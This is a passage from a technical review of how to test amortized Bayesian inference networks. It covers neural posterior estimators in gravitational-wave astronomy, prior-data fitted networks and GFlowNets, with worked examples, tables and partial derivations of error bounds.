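4. Repeat with new true values and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the algorithm is exact, the true value and the 99 samples are all draws from the same posterior. The true value is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the histogram should be flat apart from random variation. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside the range of the samples and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too broad, the ranks cluster in the middle, and if they are biased in one direction, the histogram slopes.

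The test needs many true values because a single one can mislead. Talts and colleagues point out that a correct posterior can lie far from the true value when the simulated data happen to be extreme, while a program with a coding error that makes its posteriors much too wide would appear to succeed.

A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes both tests. In the rank test, the true value and the 99 samples are 100 independent draws from the prior, so the histogram is flat. In the coverage test, the network always reports the same region, which contains 90% of the prior. The true values also come from the prior, so 90% of them fall inside. Hermans and colleagues acknowledge this limit of coverage.

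A network can also pass a calibration test while using only part of the data. If it returns the exact posterior given the data from only one of two detectors, its probabilities will still match the frequencies in simulations. The coin example shows how badly calibration can rank networks. In that example, a network is calibrated if, among all the simulations in which it gives a probability of, say, 1/3 that the coin is two-headed, the coin is two-headed in a third of them.

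| Network | Probability of two-headed after three heads | Calibrated? | Expected loss (nats) | Average KL(posterior, network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.667 | Yes | 0.191 | 0 |
| Exact, but sees only the first flip | 0.333 | Yes | 0.382 | 0.191 |
| Always returns the prior | 0.200 | Yes | 0.500 | 0.309 |
| Answers 50% after three heads, otherwise right | 0.500 | No | 0.208 | 0.017 |

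The only network to fail is much closer to the posterior than two of those that pass.

Real training can produce this fault. The stuck networks that Olischläger and colleagues describe return the prior for one unknown, and a rank test of that unknown would give a flat histogram.

Errors on different datasets can also cancel in the average. If a network's 90% regions contain the true parameters 100% of the time for half of all datasets and 80% of the time for the other half, its expected coverage is exactly 90%. Talts and colleagues state that their test gives no guarantee for any single observation, and a physicist usually has only one.

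Hermans and colleagues recommend also measuring the expected information gain, which is how much more log probability the network gives to the true parameters than the prior does, on average. In the table, the gain is zero for the network that returns the prior, 0.118 nats for the one that sees a single flip, and 0.309 for the exact posterior. The measure can detect a network that has learned nothing. But the highest possible gain is unknown without the exact posterior, so a developer who measured 0.118 could not tell that most of the information was missing.

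### Correcting a network with the likelihood

Gravitational-wave astronomy is a better place to test these networks because it has both a simulator and a likelihood. When two black holes merge, they send out ripples in space that detectors on Earth record as a faint signal in noise. For any proposed masses, spins, distance and sky position, a physicist can calculate the expected signal, subtract it from the recording, and compute how probable the remainder is as detector noise. Standard samplers repeat this calculation a very large number of times, and analyzing one event with the most detailed signal models would take several months.

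Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, let a network propose parameters and then use the likelihood to correct it. The network, called DINGO, is a neural posterior estimator for the 15 parameters of a black-hole merger. Each sample $z_i$ from its distribution $q$ receives an importance weight,

$$w_i=\frac{p(z_i)\,p(x\mid z_i)}{q(z_i\mid x)}$$

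A sample gets a large weight if the network gave it less probability than it deserved. If the network is exact, all the weights are equal, because every one of them is the evidence. The spread of the weights therefore measures the network's error. The effective sample size of $n$ weighted samples, and the sample efficiency $\epsilon$, are

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad \epsilon=\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}$$

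The network that answers 50% after three heads might produce 50 of each coin in 100 samples. Each fair coin has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each two-headed coin has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The two-headed coins have 20 of the total weight of 30, which gives the correct posterior of 2/3. The average weight is 0.3, which is the evidence. The effective sample size is 30²/10 = 90, so the efficiency is 90%.

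The efficiency also limits the distance from the posterior. With ever more samples it approaches one divided by the posterior average of $p(z\mid x)/q(z\mid x)$. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior, network})\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

For the 50% network, the bound is 0.105 nats and the actual divergence is 0.057. An efficiency of 10% limits the divergence to 2.3 nats. This bound is loose, but an examiner can compute it without the exact posterior.

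Dax and colleagues first compared their results for two real events with those of a standard MCMC program. For the harder event, GW151012, the network's distribution for the parameter that matched worst differed from the MCMC result by 0.053 nats, measured with a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. Reweighting reduced the difference to 0.002 nats, about the level at which astronomers treat two results as indistinguishable.

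They then analysed 42 events with two signal models, drawing 100,000 samples for each. The median efficiency was 10.9% with the faster model and 4.4% with the more detailed one, about a hundred times higher than standard samplers often have. An event took about ten hours on 64 processor cores with the detailed model. For most events the network's own distribution was accurate, and reweighting changed it only slightly. Errors in any combination of the 15 parameters lower the efficiency, so it can be low even when each parameter's separate distribution is nearly right.

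The network often failed to learn the phase of the wave and returned the prior for it, a fault that calibration tests cannot detect. Here it showed up as much lower efficiency, because the weights compare each complete set of parameters with the data. The researchers stopped using the network to infer the phase and instead evaluated the likelihood at 5,001 possible phases for every sample.

Neutron star mergers are harder because their signals last for minutes, and DINGO was already unreliable for signals longer than about 16 seconds. In *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2025) first make a rough estimate of one combination of the two masses, use it to remove most of the signal's oscillations, and compress the data by a factor of about 100. The network takes the estimate as an extra input, so it only has to handle a narrow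 range of masses at a time. It returns all 17 parameters in one second.

Across the four studies, average efficiency was 63.3% for GW170817 (the first detected neutron-star merger) and similar simulations, and 47.0% for a wider range of simulated signals, both using only data from before the merger. It was 31.0% for the two real events with complete data and 35.6% for hour-long signals in a planned detector. These calculations all used a compressed form of the likelihood. An earlier version of the paper, *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2024), also reports a run on GW170817 with the full likelihood, where efficiency was 11.0% and the results hardly changed.

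The last column of the table applies the bound above to the reported efficiencies.

| Data | Sample efficiency | KL(posterior, network), at most |
|---|---|---|
| GW150914, black holes | 28.8% | 1.2 nats |
| GW151012, black holes | 12.5% | 2.1 |
| Median of 42 events, faster signal model | 10.9% | 2.2 |
| Median of 42 events, detailed signal model | 4.4% | 3.1 |
| GW170817, neutron stars, before the merger | 78.9% | 0.2 |
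| GW170817, neutron stars, complete data | 10.8% | 2.2 |
| Noise altered to imitate GW150914 | 0.006% | 9.7 |
| A burst of detector noise and no signal | about 0.001% | 11.5 |

The bottom two rows show deliberate attempts to fool the network. To make the imitation, the researchers started from random noise and changed it until a simpler version of the network gave nearly the same posterior as for the real event. Someone comparing only the posteriors would have found nothing wrong, but the simpler network's efficiency on the real event was 1.48%, about 250 times its efficiency on the imitation.

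Reweighting corrects the network's errors but not a misspecified noise model. Low sampling efficiency may indicate that the data are unusual, as it did for several events with known disturbances, but drawing more samples would not fix the analysis.

### A region that no sample reached

The KL bound holds for the efficiency in the limit of infinitely many samples. In practice, a physicist estimates the efficiency from a finite number of samples, all drawn from the network being tested, and that estimate can be completely wrong.

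Suppose the exact posterior has two separate regions with half the probability each. The network describes the first region perfectly but gives the second a probability of one in a million. There is about a 90% chance that none of 100,000 samples falls in the second region. All the weights are then equal and the measured efficiency is 100%, which would suggest a KL divergence of zero. The actual divergence is 6.2 nats, and the estimated evidence is half the correct value. The physicist reports that the parameters are certainly in the first region.

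If a single sample does land in the second region, its weight is a million times that of any other. The effective sample size drops from 100,000 to 1.2. A perfect efficiency and a disastrous one can therefore come from the same network, depending on one lucky draw. (GFlowNets have the same weakness when researchers test them only on objects that they generated themselves.)

The training loss used by Dax and colleagues makes missed modes less likely, but it doesn't rule them out when training stops at a finite loss. They say the loss ensures that secondary modes are not missed, because KL(posterior, network) is infinite if the network gives zero probability to any part of the posterior. In the example, though, the network gives the missed region a probability of one in a million, which adds a finite 6.2 nats to the loss on that dataset. If such datasets are rare among the simulations, the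 miss adds almost nothing to the average loss.

Their supplementary material is more careful, reporting that on real data the network occasionally gives far too little probability to some parts of the parameter space. A small sample may miss these parts entirely, which makes both the estimated evidence and its estimated error too low. They suggest plotting the estimated evidence against the number of samples. A steady curve is reassuring, but sudden jumps show that rare samples with huge weights are arriving. Such jumps occurred for GW200129, an event whose data contain a noise disturbance and whose signal may not fit either model. The check can only find regions that the drawn samples reach.

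A stronger check starts from samples drawn without the network. For GW151012, the researchers took about a million samples from a standard program, fitted a new distribution to them, and reweighted samples from that distribution instead of the network's. The log evidence was −16412.89, compared with −16412.88 from the network, each with an error of 0.01. If the network had missed half of the posterior, its log evidence would have been too low by 0.69. The researchers note that the test is not fully independent and doesn't completely rule out a bias, since the standard program could have missed the same region. The test also took too much computation for routine use, with 50 runs of about a day each.

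### Networks that predict without naming a hypothesis

Prior-data fitted networks, which Hülskamp and colleagues studied, are posterior estimators that return only the posterior predictive for a missing label in a table, not a distribution over parameters. TabPFN is the best-known example. To train such a network, the developer draws a rule from the prior, generates a table from it, hides one label, and scores the network by the log probability it gives to that label. By the same argument as for neural posterior estimation, the expected loss equals the average KL(posterior predictive, network) plus a constant.

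Here the natural reference is a Gaussian process, a prior over functions for which the exact posterior predictive has a formula. If $K$ contains the prior covariances between the $n$ observed points, $k_*$ those between the new point and the observed ones, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $y$ the observed values, the mean prediction is

$$m=k_*^{\top}\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,y$$

A developer can train a network on functions drawn from a Gaussian process and compare each answer with this formula. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift*, explain why the two should differ. The exact formula inverts a matrix, which takes computation time that grows as $n^3$. Prior-data fitted networks usually use attention, which averages the observed values, weighted by how similar each point is to the new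 one. Attention only approximates the inverse by rescaling the weights to add up to 1, and its computation time grows as $n^2$.

The inverse accounts for repeated information. Suppose two nearly noiseless measurements at one point both give 1, a measurement at a second point gives −1, and the new point is halfway between. With a prior that is symmetric around zero, the exact mean is 0, because repeating a noiseless measurement adds no information. A similarity-weighted average counts the repeated point twice and gives 1/3. A deep network can learn to correct for this, but how well depends on its training.

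The weighting also determines which errors shrink as the table gets longer. Suppose a table contains equal numbers of the two kinds of case from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and a network averages all rows equally. As rows are added, its answer approaches 0.55 for every new case. The random error shrinks, but a systematic error of 0.35 remains. To remove it, the network must give more and more of the weight to rows that resemble the new case, and lengthening the table does not guarantee that it will. A user who sees the predictions settle down as the table grows could easily mistake this for convergence to the right answer.

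### Data unlike the training simulations

Every guarantee so far applies to data from the training distribution, but real instruments drift away from it. The noise in gravitational-wave detectors changes over an observing run, so a network trained on noise from the first weeks will later receive data unlike its simulations. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022) compares networks trained on early noise, on noise from the whole run, and on artificially generated noise spectra, using importance-sampled posteriors as the reference. The median efficiency after reweighting was 36.8% for 37 events, with a simpler signal model and a narrower prior than in the study of 42 events.

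The effect of a shift between training and test data is hard to interpret without a reference posterior. Shreshtth and colleagues trained two networks to estimate the 20 coefficients of a linear regression from data with bell-shaped noise, then tested them on noise that was lopsided or had several peaks. They measured the squared error of the estimated coefficients.

| Network and test noise | After 10 passes | After 100 passes | After 500 passes |
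|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets, bell-shaped | 39.8 | 4.70 | 3.65 |
| Deep Sets, several peaks | 41.5 | 6.15 | 4.35 |
| Set Transformer, bell-shaped | 30.8 | 4.96 | 0.81 |
| Set Transformer, several peaks | 32.2 | 4.67 | 0.96 |

Deep Sets summarizes each observation separately and adds up the summaries, while the Set Transformer uses attention between observations. After 500 training passes, the noise with several peaks raised the error by just under 20% for both networks, and lopsided noise made almost no difference. Training length had a much larger effect, with the Set Transformer's error falling by a factor of six between 100 and 500 passes. A developer who stopped at 100 would have accepted a large finite-training error and seen little difference between the two networks.

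The small effect of the shift is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The networks in this test returned a single estimate for each coefficient, and an estimate can stay accurate while a stated uncertainty around it becomes badly wrong. The experiment also changed only the noise, not the range of coefficients or inputs. In the revised version of *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) still warn that accuracy and stability degrade once the data-generating process differs from the training conditions.

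Another experiment by Shreshtth and colleagues shows how much the choice of reference matters. Every regression problem used one of $K$ fixed sets of 20 coefficients, and the networks had to work out which one from 10 to 30 noisy observations. With $K=5$ the squared errors were 0.48 for Deep Sets and 0.35 for the Set Transformer, and with $K=50$ they were 9.3 and 7.1. Shreshtth and colleagues compare these errors with that of ordinary least squares, which was in the thousands or higher, and conclude that for small $K$ the networks effectively approximate the best possible Bayesian estimator.

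But exact inference would do much better. With the variances they used, the squared distance between two sets of coefficients is about 360. A single observation then favours the correct set by about 180 nats on average, and ten observations by about 1,800. Even with 50 sets to choose from, the exact posterior would identify the correct one almost every time, with practically zero error. Nearly all of the networks' error is therefore amortization error, and it grew roughly twentyfold as the number of hypotheses rose from 5 to 50. Least squares did badly because it does not use the short list of possible answers, and with fewer than 20 observations it cannot determine 20 coefficients.

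They also measured stability by generating many datasets from the same coefficients and computing how much the estimates varied. The variation fell as the datasets grew, and the Set Transformer varied less than Deep Sets under every kind of noise. They interpret low variation as a sign of reliable estimates, but a network that ignored its data and always returned the same estimate would have zero variation, the best possible score.

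## GFlowNets compared with posteriors that can be listed in full

The physicists' hypotheses were short lists of numbers. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is designed for objects with parts, such as molecules or diagrams of causes, which it builds step by step. Training pushes it to sample objects in proportion to a given positive reward, and if the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the target is the posterior. On small problems a computer can list every object, so researchers can compare the network with the exact posterior rather than with another approximation. (GFlowNets are also one of the training methods considered for the Scientist AI.)

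### Steps, trajectories and rewards

A patient may have disease A, disease B, both or neither. A GFlowNet starts from an empty diagnosis, and at each step it either adds a disease or stops. Each partial diagnosis is a state, and a sequence of steps from the empty diagnosis to a stop is a complete trajectory. The forward policy is the probability the network assigns to each possible next step.

Suppose the prior times the likelihood is 0.01 for neither disease, 0.02 for A alone, 0.03 for B alone and 0.04 for both. These rewards add up to 0.10, so the posterior probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

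Two trajectories lead to the diagnosis of both diseases, because the network can add A first or B first. If each trajectory's probability were proportional to its final reward, this diagnosis would count twice and get 0.08/0.14, or 57%, instead of 40%. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, describes this bias in a standard form of reinforcement learning. The bias can become extreme for larger objects, since ten parts can be added in more than 3.6 million orders.

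A GFlowNet avoids the bias with a backward policy, which assigns a probability to each way of undoing the last step. In the example, this policy removes A or B from the double diagnosis with probability 1/2 each, which splits the reward of 0.04 equally between the two trajectories. The developer can fix the backward policy in advance or train it. The network also learns a number $Z$, its estimate of the total reward. For a posterior, the total reward is the evidence.

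A balance loss measures how far these quantities are from agreeing. The trajectory balance loss, which Malkin and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this for a complete trajectory $\tau$ that passes through states $s_0,\dots,s_n$ and ends in object $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau)=\left(\ln\frac{Z\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{R(x)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

Here $P_F$ is the forward policy, $P_B$ the backward policy and $R$ the reward. Stopping counts as a step, with a backward probability of 1.

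A perfectly trained network for the example has $Z=0.10$. From the empty diagnosis it stops with probability 0.1, adds A with 0.4 and adds B with 0.5. After A it stops half the time, and after B it stops 60% of the time. The numerator and denominator then agree on all five trajectories:

| Trajectory | Forward probability | $Z$ × forward | Reward × backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 |
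| Add A, stop | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 × 1 |
| Add B, stop | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 × 1 |
| Add A, add B, stop | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 × 1/2 |
| Add B, add A, stop | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 × 1/2 |

The last two rows give the double diagnosis a total probability of 0.4, as the posterior requires.

The same holds for any set of objects. Write $P_F(\tau)$ for the product of the forward probabilities and $P_B(\tau\mid x)$ for the product of the backward ones. If the loss is zero on every trajectory, then

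$$\begin{aligned}
Z\,P_F(\tau)&=R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x) &&\text{for every trajectory}\\
Z\,P(x)&=R(x) &&\text{after summing over the trajectories that end in } x\\
Z&=\textstyle\sum_{x'}R(x') &&\text{after summing over all objects}
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows because the probabilities of all the ways to take $x$ apart sum to 1, and the third because the network's probabilities for all objects sum to 1. Together they give $P(x)=R(x)/\sum_{x'}R(x')$, which is the posterior.

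The proof needs zero loss on every trajectory, including those the network never generates. Suppose a network never adds B. It stops at once with probability 1/3, adds A and then stops with probability 2/3, and has $Z=0.03$. Its loss is exactly zero on both trajectories that it can produce, although it misses 70% of the posterior. (A real network's loss is never exactly zero anywhere, and the bounds for that case come later.)

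### Where the training trajectories come from

When a GFlowNet trains on trajectories that it has just generated, it is doing a form of variational inference. Malkin and colleagues set out the connection in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (2023). Let $q(\tau)$ be the network's probability for a trajectory and $p(\tau)$ the target probability, which is $R(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)$ divided by the total reward. With a fixed backward policy, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the forward policy is

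$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[\nabla\mathcal{L}(\tau)\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\Big[\Big(\ln\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}+c\Big)\nabla\ln q(\tau)\Big]=2\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$$

The constant $c$ is the error in $\ln Z$. It drops out because the probabilities $q(\tau)$ always add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla\ln q(\tau)$ is zero. A GFlowNet trained on its own samples therefore moves on average in the direction that reduces KL(network, target), which penalizes missed modes less than KL(target, network) does.

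A GFlowNet can also learn from trajectories that it did not generate. An average of $\ln(q/p)$ equals the KL divergence only if the trajectories come from $q$. But the balance loss is zero on every trajectory when the network is exact, so its minimum is the same for any source that can produce all trajectories. Developers therefore mix in random steps, trajectories stored from earlier in training, or trajectories built backwards from a known good object.

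One outside example makes a large difference for the network that misses disease B. If the network adds B with a probability of one in a million, its loss is about 191 on the trajectory "add B, stop" and zero on the trajectories it usually generates. But random steps are unlikely to find such an example when it is a rare combination of many parts.

### Every graph on five variables

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others and never form a loop. Biologists use such graphs to describe, for example, which proteins in a cell regulate which others. When data are limited, several graphs often fit about equally well. Choosing one can then give confident but wrong predictions, whereas a posterior over graphs keeps the alternatives.

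There are 29,281 directed acyclic graphs on five variables, 3.8 million on six, and more than 10²² on eleven. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet called DAG-GFlowNet to sample these graphs. It starts each graph with no arrows and adds one at a time, and a filter blocks any arrow that would close a loop. The reward is the graph's prior probability times the likelihood of the data, averaged over the possible strengths of the arrows.

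Every partial graph here is also a finished graph with its own reward, so the researchers could use a balance loss for single steps. For a step from graph $G$ to graph $G'$, the loss is zero if

$$R(G')\,P_B(G\mid G')\,P_F(\text{stop}\mid G)=R(G)\,P_F(G'\mid G)\,P_F(\text{stop}\mid G')$$

In the disease example, for the step from the empty diagnosis to A, the left side is 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 and the right side is 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.002. This condition, a version of detailed balance, requires only the ratio of two rewards, so it avoids estimating $Z$. The ratio also takes little computation, because adding an arrow changes the score of only the variable it points to.

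DAG-GFlowNet learns the posterior for a single dataset and must be retrained for each new one. It amortizes over partial graphs rather than datasets, using the same weights for every partial graph. A table with separate probabilities for each partial graph could represent any distribution over graphs, so the approximation gap is zero and all of the network's error is amortization gap.

To measure that error, the researchers generated 100 observations from each of 20 random five-variable networks and computed the reward of all 29,281 possible graphs. They then compared the GFlowNet's estimates of three probabilities with the exact values: that a particular arrow exists, that a path of arrows connects two variables, and that one variable is in another's Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes all others irrelevant for predicting it. The estimates correlated strongly with the exact values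 for all three.

A successor called JSP-GFN samples the graph and then the strengths of its arrows. In *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters with a Single Generative Flow Network*, Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023) repeated the five-variable test with 20 new datasets of 100 observations. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the probability of an arrow.

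| Method | Error in arrow probabilities | Correlation with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| VBG (GFlowNet for the graph only) | 0.237 | 0.816 |
| Repeated search on resampled data, GES | 0.263 | 0.635 |
| Repeated search on resampled data, PC | 0.305 | 0.570 |
| DiBS (variational) | 0.312 | 0.737 |
| MCMC, graph and strengths together | 0.357 | 0.067 |
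| MCMC, graph and strengths in turn | 0.357 | 0.028 |

An error of about two percentage points is impressive, and the errors for paths and Markov blankets were similar, so the table is good evidence that JSP-GFN is accurate on small graphs. It is weak evidence that JSP-GFN beats a well-run sampler, because correlations close to zero mean that the MCMC chains were far from convergence.

A second version of JSP-GFN used a richer family of distributions for the arrow strengths, which contains the exact posterior. Its error in arrow probabilities was 0.019, no better than the simpler version's. The researchers suggest that the network was harder to train because the richer family required more outputs.

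The JSP-GFN paper's test of the arrow strengths is flawed. It samples strengths from each method and averages their negative log probability under the exact posterior. The paper states that correct sampling minimizes this score, but a method that always returned the most probable strengths would score lower. For one strength with a Gaussian posterior, it would score half a nat lower than exact sampling. JSP-GFN's good score therefore shows that its samples are plausible, but doesn't show whether they are spread out enough.

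Comparing arrow probabilities is also a limited check, because different distributions can have the same ones. In the disease example, the posterior probability of A is 60% and that of B is 70%. A network that returned A alone 30% of the time, B alone 40% and both 30% would match both probabilities exactly. But it would never return the healthy diagnosis, which has a posterior probability of 10%, and its total variation distance from the posterior would be 0.2.

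### Graphs too numerous to list

Dynamic programming can sometimes compute exact arrow probabilities without listing the graphs. Exact probabilities are available for measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, taken under conditions that include six interventions. Researchers score methods on these data by how well their arrow probabilities separate the arrows in biologists' consensus graph from all other possible arrows, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact posterior scored 0.816, DAG-GFlowNet 0.700 and an MCMC method 0.665.

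An inaccurate posterior could by luck score higher than the exact one, because the score measures agreement with a separate consensus graph. The exact posterior's score is therefore not strictly an upper bound, although Deleu and colleagues treat it as one. But two methods with the same arrow probabilities would have the same score, so if the exact calculation used the same prior and likelihood, DAG-GFlowNet's arrow probabilities differed noticeably from the exact posterior's. DAG-GFlowNet's graphs also had 30.7 arrows on average, while the MCMC method's had 26.0, so at least one of the two approximations was clearly wrong.

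Another partial check is whether a sampler gives equal probability to equivalent graphs, which imply the same statistical independences. The exact posterior does so under the scoring rule used for another set of these protein data. DAG-GFlowNet sampled different members of the same equivalence class, as it should, but BCD Nets produced only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples. This check can detect a sampler that has collapsed onto a few graphs without needing a reference posterior, but it cannot show whether the classes have the right probabilities.

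More data made training harder. With many observations, the posterior concentrates on a few graphs, and adding a single arrow can change the reward by an enormous factor that the network has to reproduce. Rescaling the log rewards, as is common for large numbers in machine learning, would make the target distribution flatter than the posterior. The accuracy on five variables and 100 observations therefore may not hold for a larger dataset, even with the same number of variables.

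JSP-GFN had the same difficulty. For problems without a reference posterior, Deleu and colleagues sampled graphs and strengths from the network and plotted each sample's log probability under the network against its log reward. An exact sampler gives a straight line with slope 1. The slope was close to 1 for simulated data with 20 variables and 100 observations. It was not close to 1 for 4,200 protein measurements, but it was much closer for a random subset of 100 measurements.

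The researchers say that a good slope indicates accuracy at least around the modes that the network captures. It doesn't show whether the network has missed other modes. For example, the network that never adds disease B produces the empty diagnosis and A in the correct ratio of 1 to 2, so its two points lie on a line with a slope of exactly 1. The missing 70% would shift the whole line upwards, but nobody could detect the shift without knowing the evidence.

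### Too much probability on poor objects

Missed modes make a sampler too narrow, but stopping training early can make it too broad. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) chose five tasks with few enough objects to enumerate, so they knew the exact distribution of rewards under the target. They compared this with the rewards of objects sampled from the network.

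At the start of training, a network's steps are close to random and it spreads its probability widely, mostly over objects with low rewards. Training has to remove that probability, and it often did so slowly or incompletely. The table shows the network's mean reward as a percentage of the target's and, where this reached 100%, the number of training rounds.

| Task | Number of objects | Trajectory balance | With three changes to training |
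|---|---|---|---|
| DNA strings binding SIX6 | 65,536 | 98.0% | 100% (4,560) |
| DNA strings binding PHO4 | 1,048,576 | 78.3% | 73% |
| Small molecules, QM9 | 58,765 | 100% (8,405) | 98.5% |
| Small molecules, sEH | 34,012,224 | 100% (45,840) | 100% (5,570) |
| Bags of 13 letters | about 100 billion | 100% (13,820) | 100% (7,440) |

Over 50,000 rounds of the SIX6 task, the standard network drew 800,000 samples, more than 12 times the number of possible strings, but it still settled slightly below the target. With that many samples, too little data does not easily explain the error.

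The three changes alter how the network learns. One trains more often on the best objects found so far. Another gives the network the state each step would lead to as well as the current state. The last steers trajectories through fragments that high-reward objects have in common, so that the network learns which parts matter. Together they cut the training time for sEH to about an eighth and fixed the SIX6 error in under a tenth of the rounds that the standard network had used. More training with the standard method might never have closed the SIX6 gap. On PHO4, the same three changes made the result worse.

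GFlowNets also oversample poor objects in other tasks. Shen and colleagues point to an earlier molecule study in which the slope of log probability against log reward was 0.58 after training. At that slope, a molecule with ten times the reward of another appears only 3.8 times as often. Shen and colleagues warn that developers usually stop training when progress stops or the budget runs out. Since the target's mean reward is normally unknown, nobody would notice that the network's samples have a lower mean reward.

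The researchers' comparison of mean rewards is one-sided, as they acknowledge, because a network can match the target's mean while giving every object the wrong probability. In the disease example, the target's mean reward is 0.03, and a network that always diagnosed B alone would match it exactly. They also used a statistic that compares the whole distribution of rewards, which would detect this failure but not a network that swapped probability between objects with equal rewards.

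### Hypotheses left out of training

On realistic problems, a GFlowNet is trained on only a tiny fraction of the objects, and its probabilities for the rest depend on how it generalizes. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024) tested this generalization in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* by withholding objects from training. The objects were cells of a square grid. The network starts in one corner and, at each step, either increases one coordinate by 1 or stops. Nine regions of the grid have high rewards, and every other cell has a reward of 0.001.

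The grids ranged from 8 by 8 to 30 by 30 cells, and about three-quarters of the cells, chosen at random, were excluded from training. Because the grids were small, the researchers could compute the network's exact probability for every cell, including the excluded ones. They compared the network's distribution with the target using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and is always finite.

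Networks trained with a detailed balance loss recovered the hidden cells slightly better than those trained with trajectory balance. A variant that also uses the rewards of unfinished objects did best. Krichel and colleagues caution that most practical problems have no such rewards, but every partial graph has one, and Deleu notes that DAG-GFlowNet's loss is a special case of this variant. The ranking of the losses is tentative because the grids are toy problems and the researchers call for tests in harder settings.

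Withholding distant cells was a harder test than withholding random ones. During training in one run, the network could not stop more than 7 steps from the starting cell, but it still placed the unseen peaks correctly. In another run, with a limit of 12 steps, it did worse on the cells furthest from any it had trained on.

A network can recover hidden rewards only if they can be predicted from the visible ones. Shen and colleagues make the same point about molecules, where a fragment that helps in one molecule often helps in another. If a hypothesis is probable for a reason that no other hypothesis shares, training will not raise the probability the network assigns it until a trajectory reaches it.

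### Hidden reasoning in language models

Language models are the largest networks to which researchers have applied these methods. A language model writes from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so only one trajectory leads to each text. The backward policy therefore has no probability to divide among trajectories, and anyone with the weights can calculate the probability of a given text exactly.

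To make such a model sample from a posterior, a developer can start from a pretrained model and treat its probabilities as the prior. Deleu derives the general result. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty, the KL divergence between the new model's steps and those of the original, or anchor, model. With the penalty at full weight, the optimal new model samples texts with probability

$$P(x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{anchor}}(x)\,\exp\big(\text{reward}(x)\big)$$

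If the reward is the log likelihood, the target distribution is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same kind of objective, with a reward that represents people's preferences instead of a likelihood.

The anchor can also be a GFlowNet that approximates the posterior from earlier data. A new observation then requires only an update, with the likelihood of that observation as the reward. The updated posterior is exact only if the anchor was exact. If the earlier network gave a hypothesis zero probability, the update cannot recover it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. When the anchor is a pretrained language model, a very low probability for a good line of reasoning has the same effect, but this error is in the prior, so it is misspecification rather than an inference gap.

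Hu and colleagues applied GFlowNet training to language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023). They treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as the hidden variable. The prior is the model's probability of the reasoning given the question, and the likelihood is its probability of the answer given both. The posterior cannot be listed in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token texts. The researchers instead measured how often the fine-tuned model answered correctly and, on text-completion tasks, how probable and how varied its samples were.

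Accuracy is a poor measure of the inference gap, even though it is what most users want. If several lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, a model that always produces one of them can be as accurate as a model that samples each with its posterior probability. Varied samples show that a model has not collapsed completely, but a sampler that is broader than the posterior also produces varied text.

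A stricter check is to compute, for any two lines of reasoning, the ratio of their probabilities under the fine-tuned model and the ratio of their products of prior and likelihood. The two ratios should be equal. This check can expose errors among the texts an examiner has, but it gives no information about probable reasoning that neither the model nor the examiner has produced.

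## What a small GFlowNet loss proves about the sampler

A GFlowNet samples exactly from its target if its balance loss is zero on every trajectory, but training always stops at a positive loss. Several recent theorems bound the sampler's error at that loss, but each also requires information about trajectories the network may never have generated.

### When every trajectory has a small error

The zero-loss proof covers all trajectories, including those the network never generates, so Deleu requires the training distribution to give every trajectory a positive probability. That is enough for the proof, but training may stop before sampling a trajectory whose probability is one in a billion.

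The simplest remedy is to require a small error everywhere. Define the log error of a trajectory as

$$h(\tau)=\ln\frac{Z\,P_F(\tau)}{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}$$

so that the trajectory balance loss is $h(\tau)^2$. Here $Z$ is the total reward that the network has learned, and $Z^*$ will be the true total. If the log error is between $-b$ and $b$ on every trajectory, the sums from the zero-loss proof become inequalities:

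$$\begin{aligned}
e^{-b}R(x)&\le Z\,P(x)\le e^{b}R(x) &&\text{after summing over the trajectories that end in } x\\
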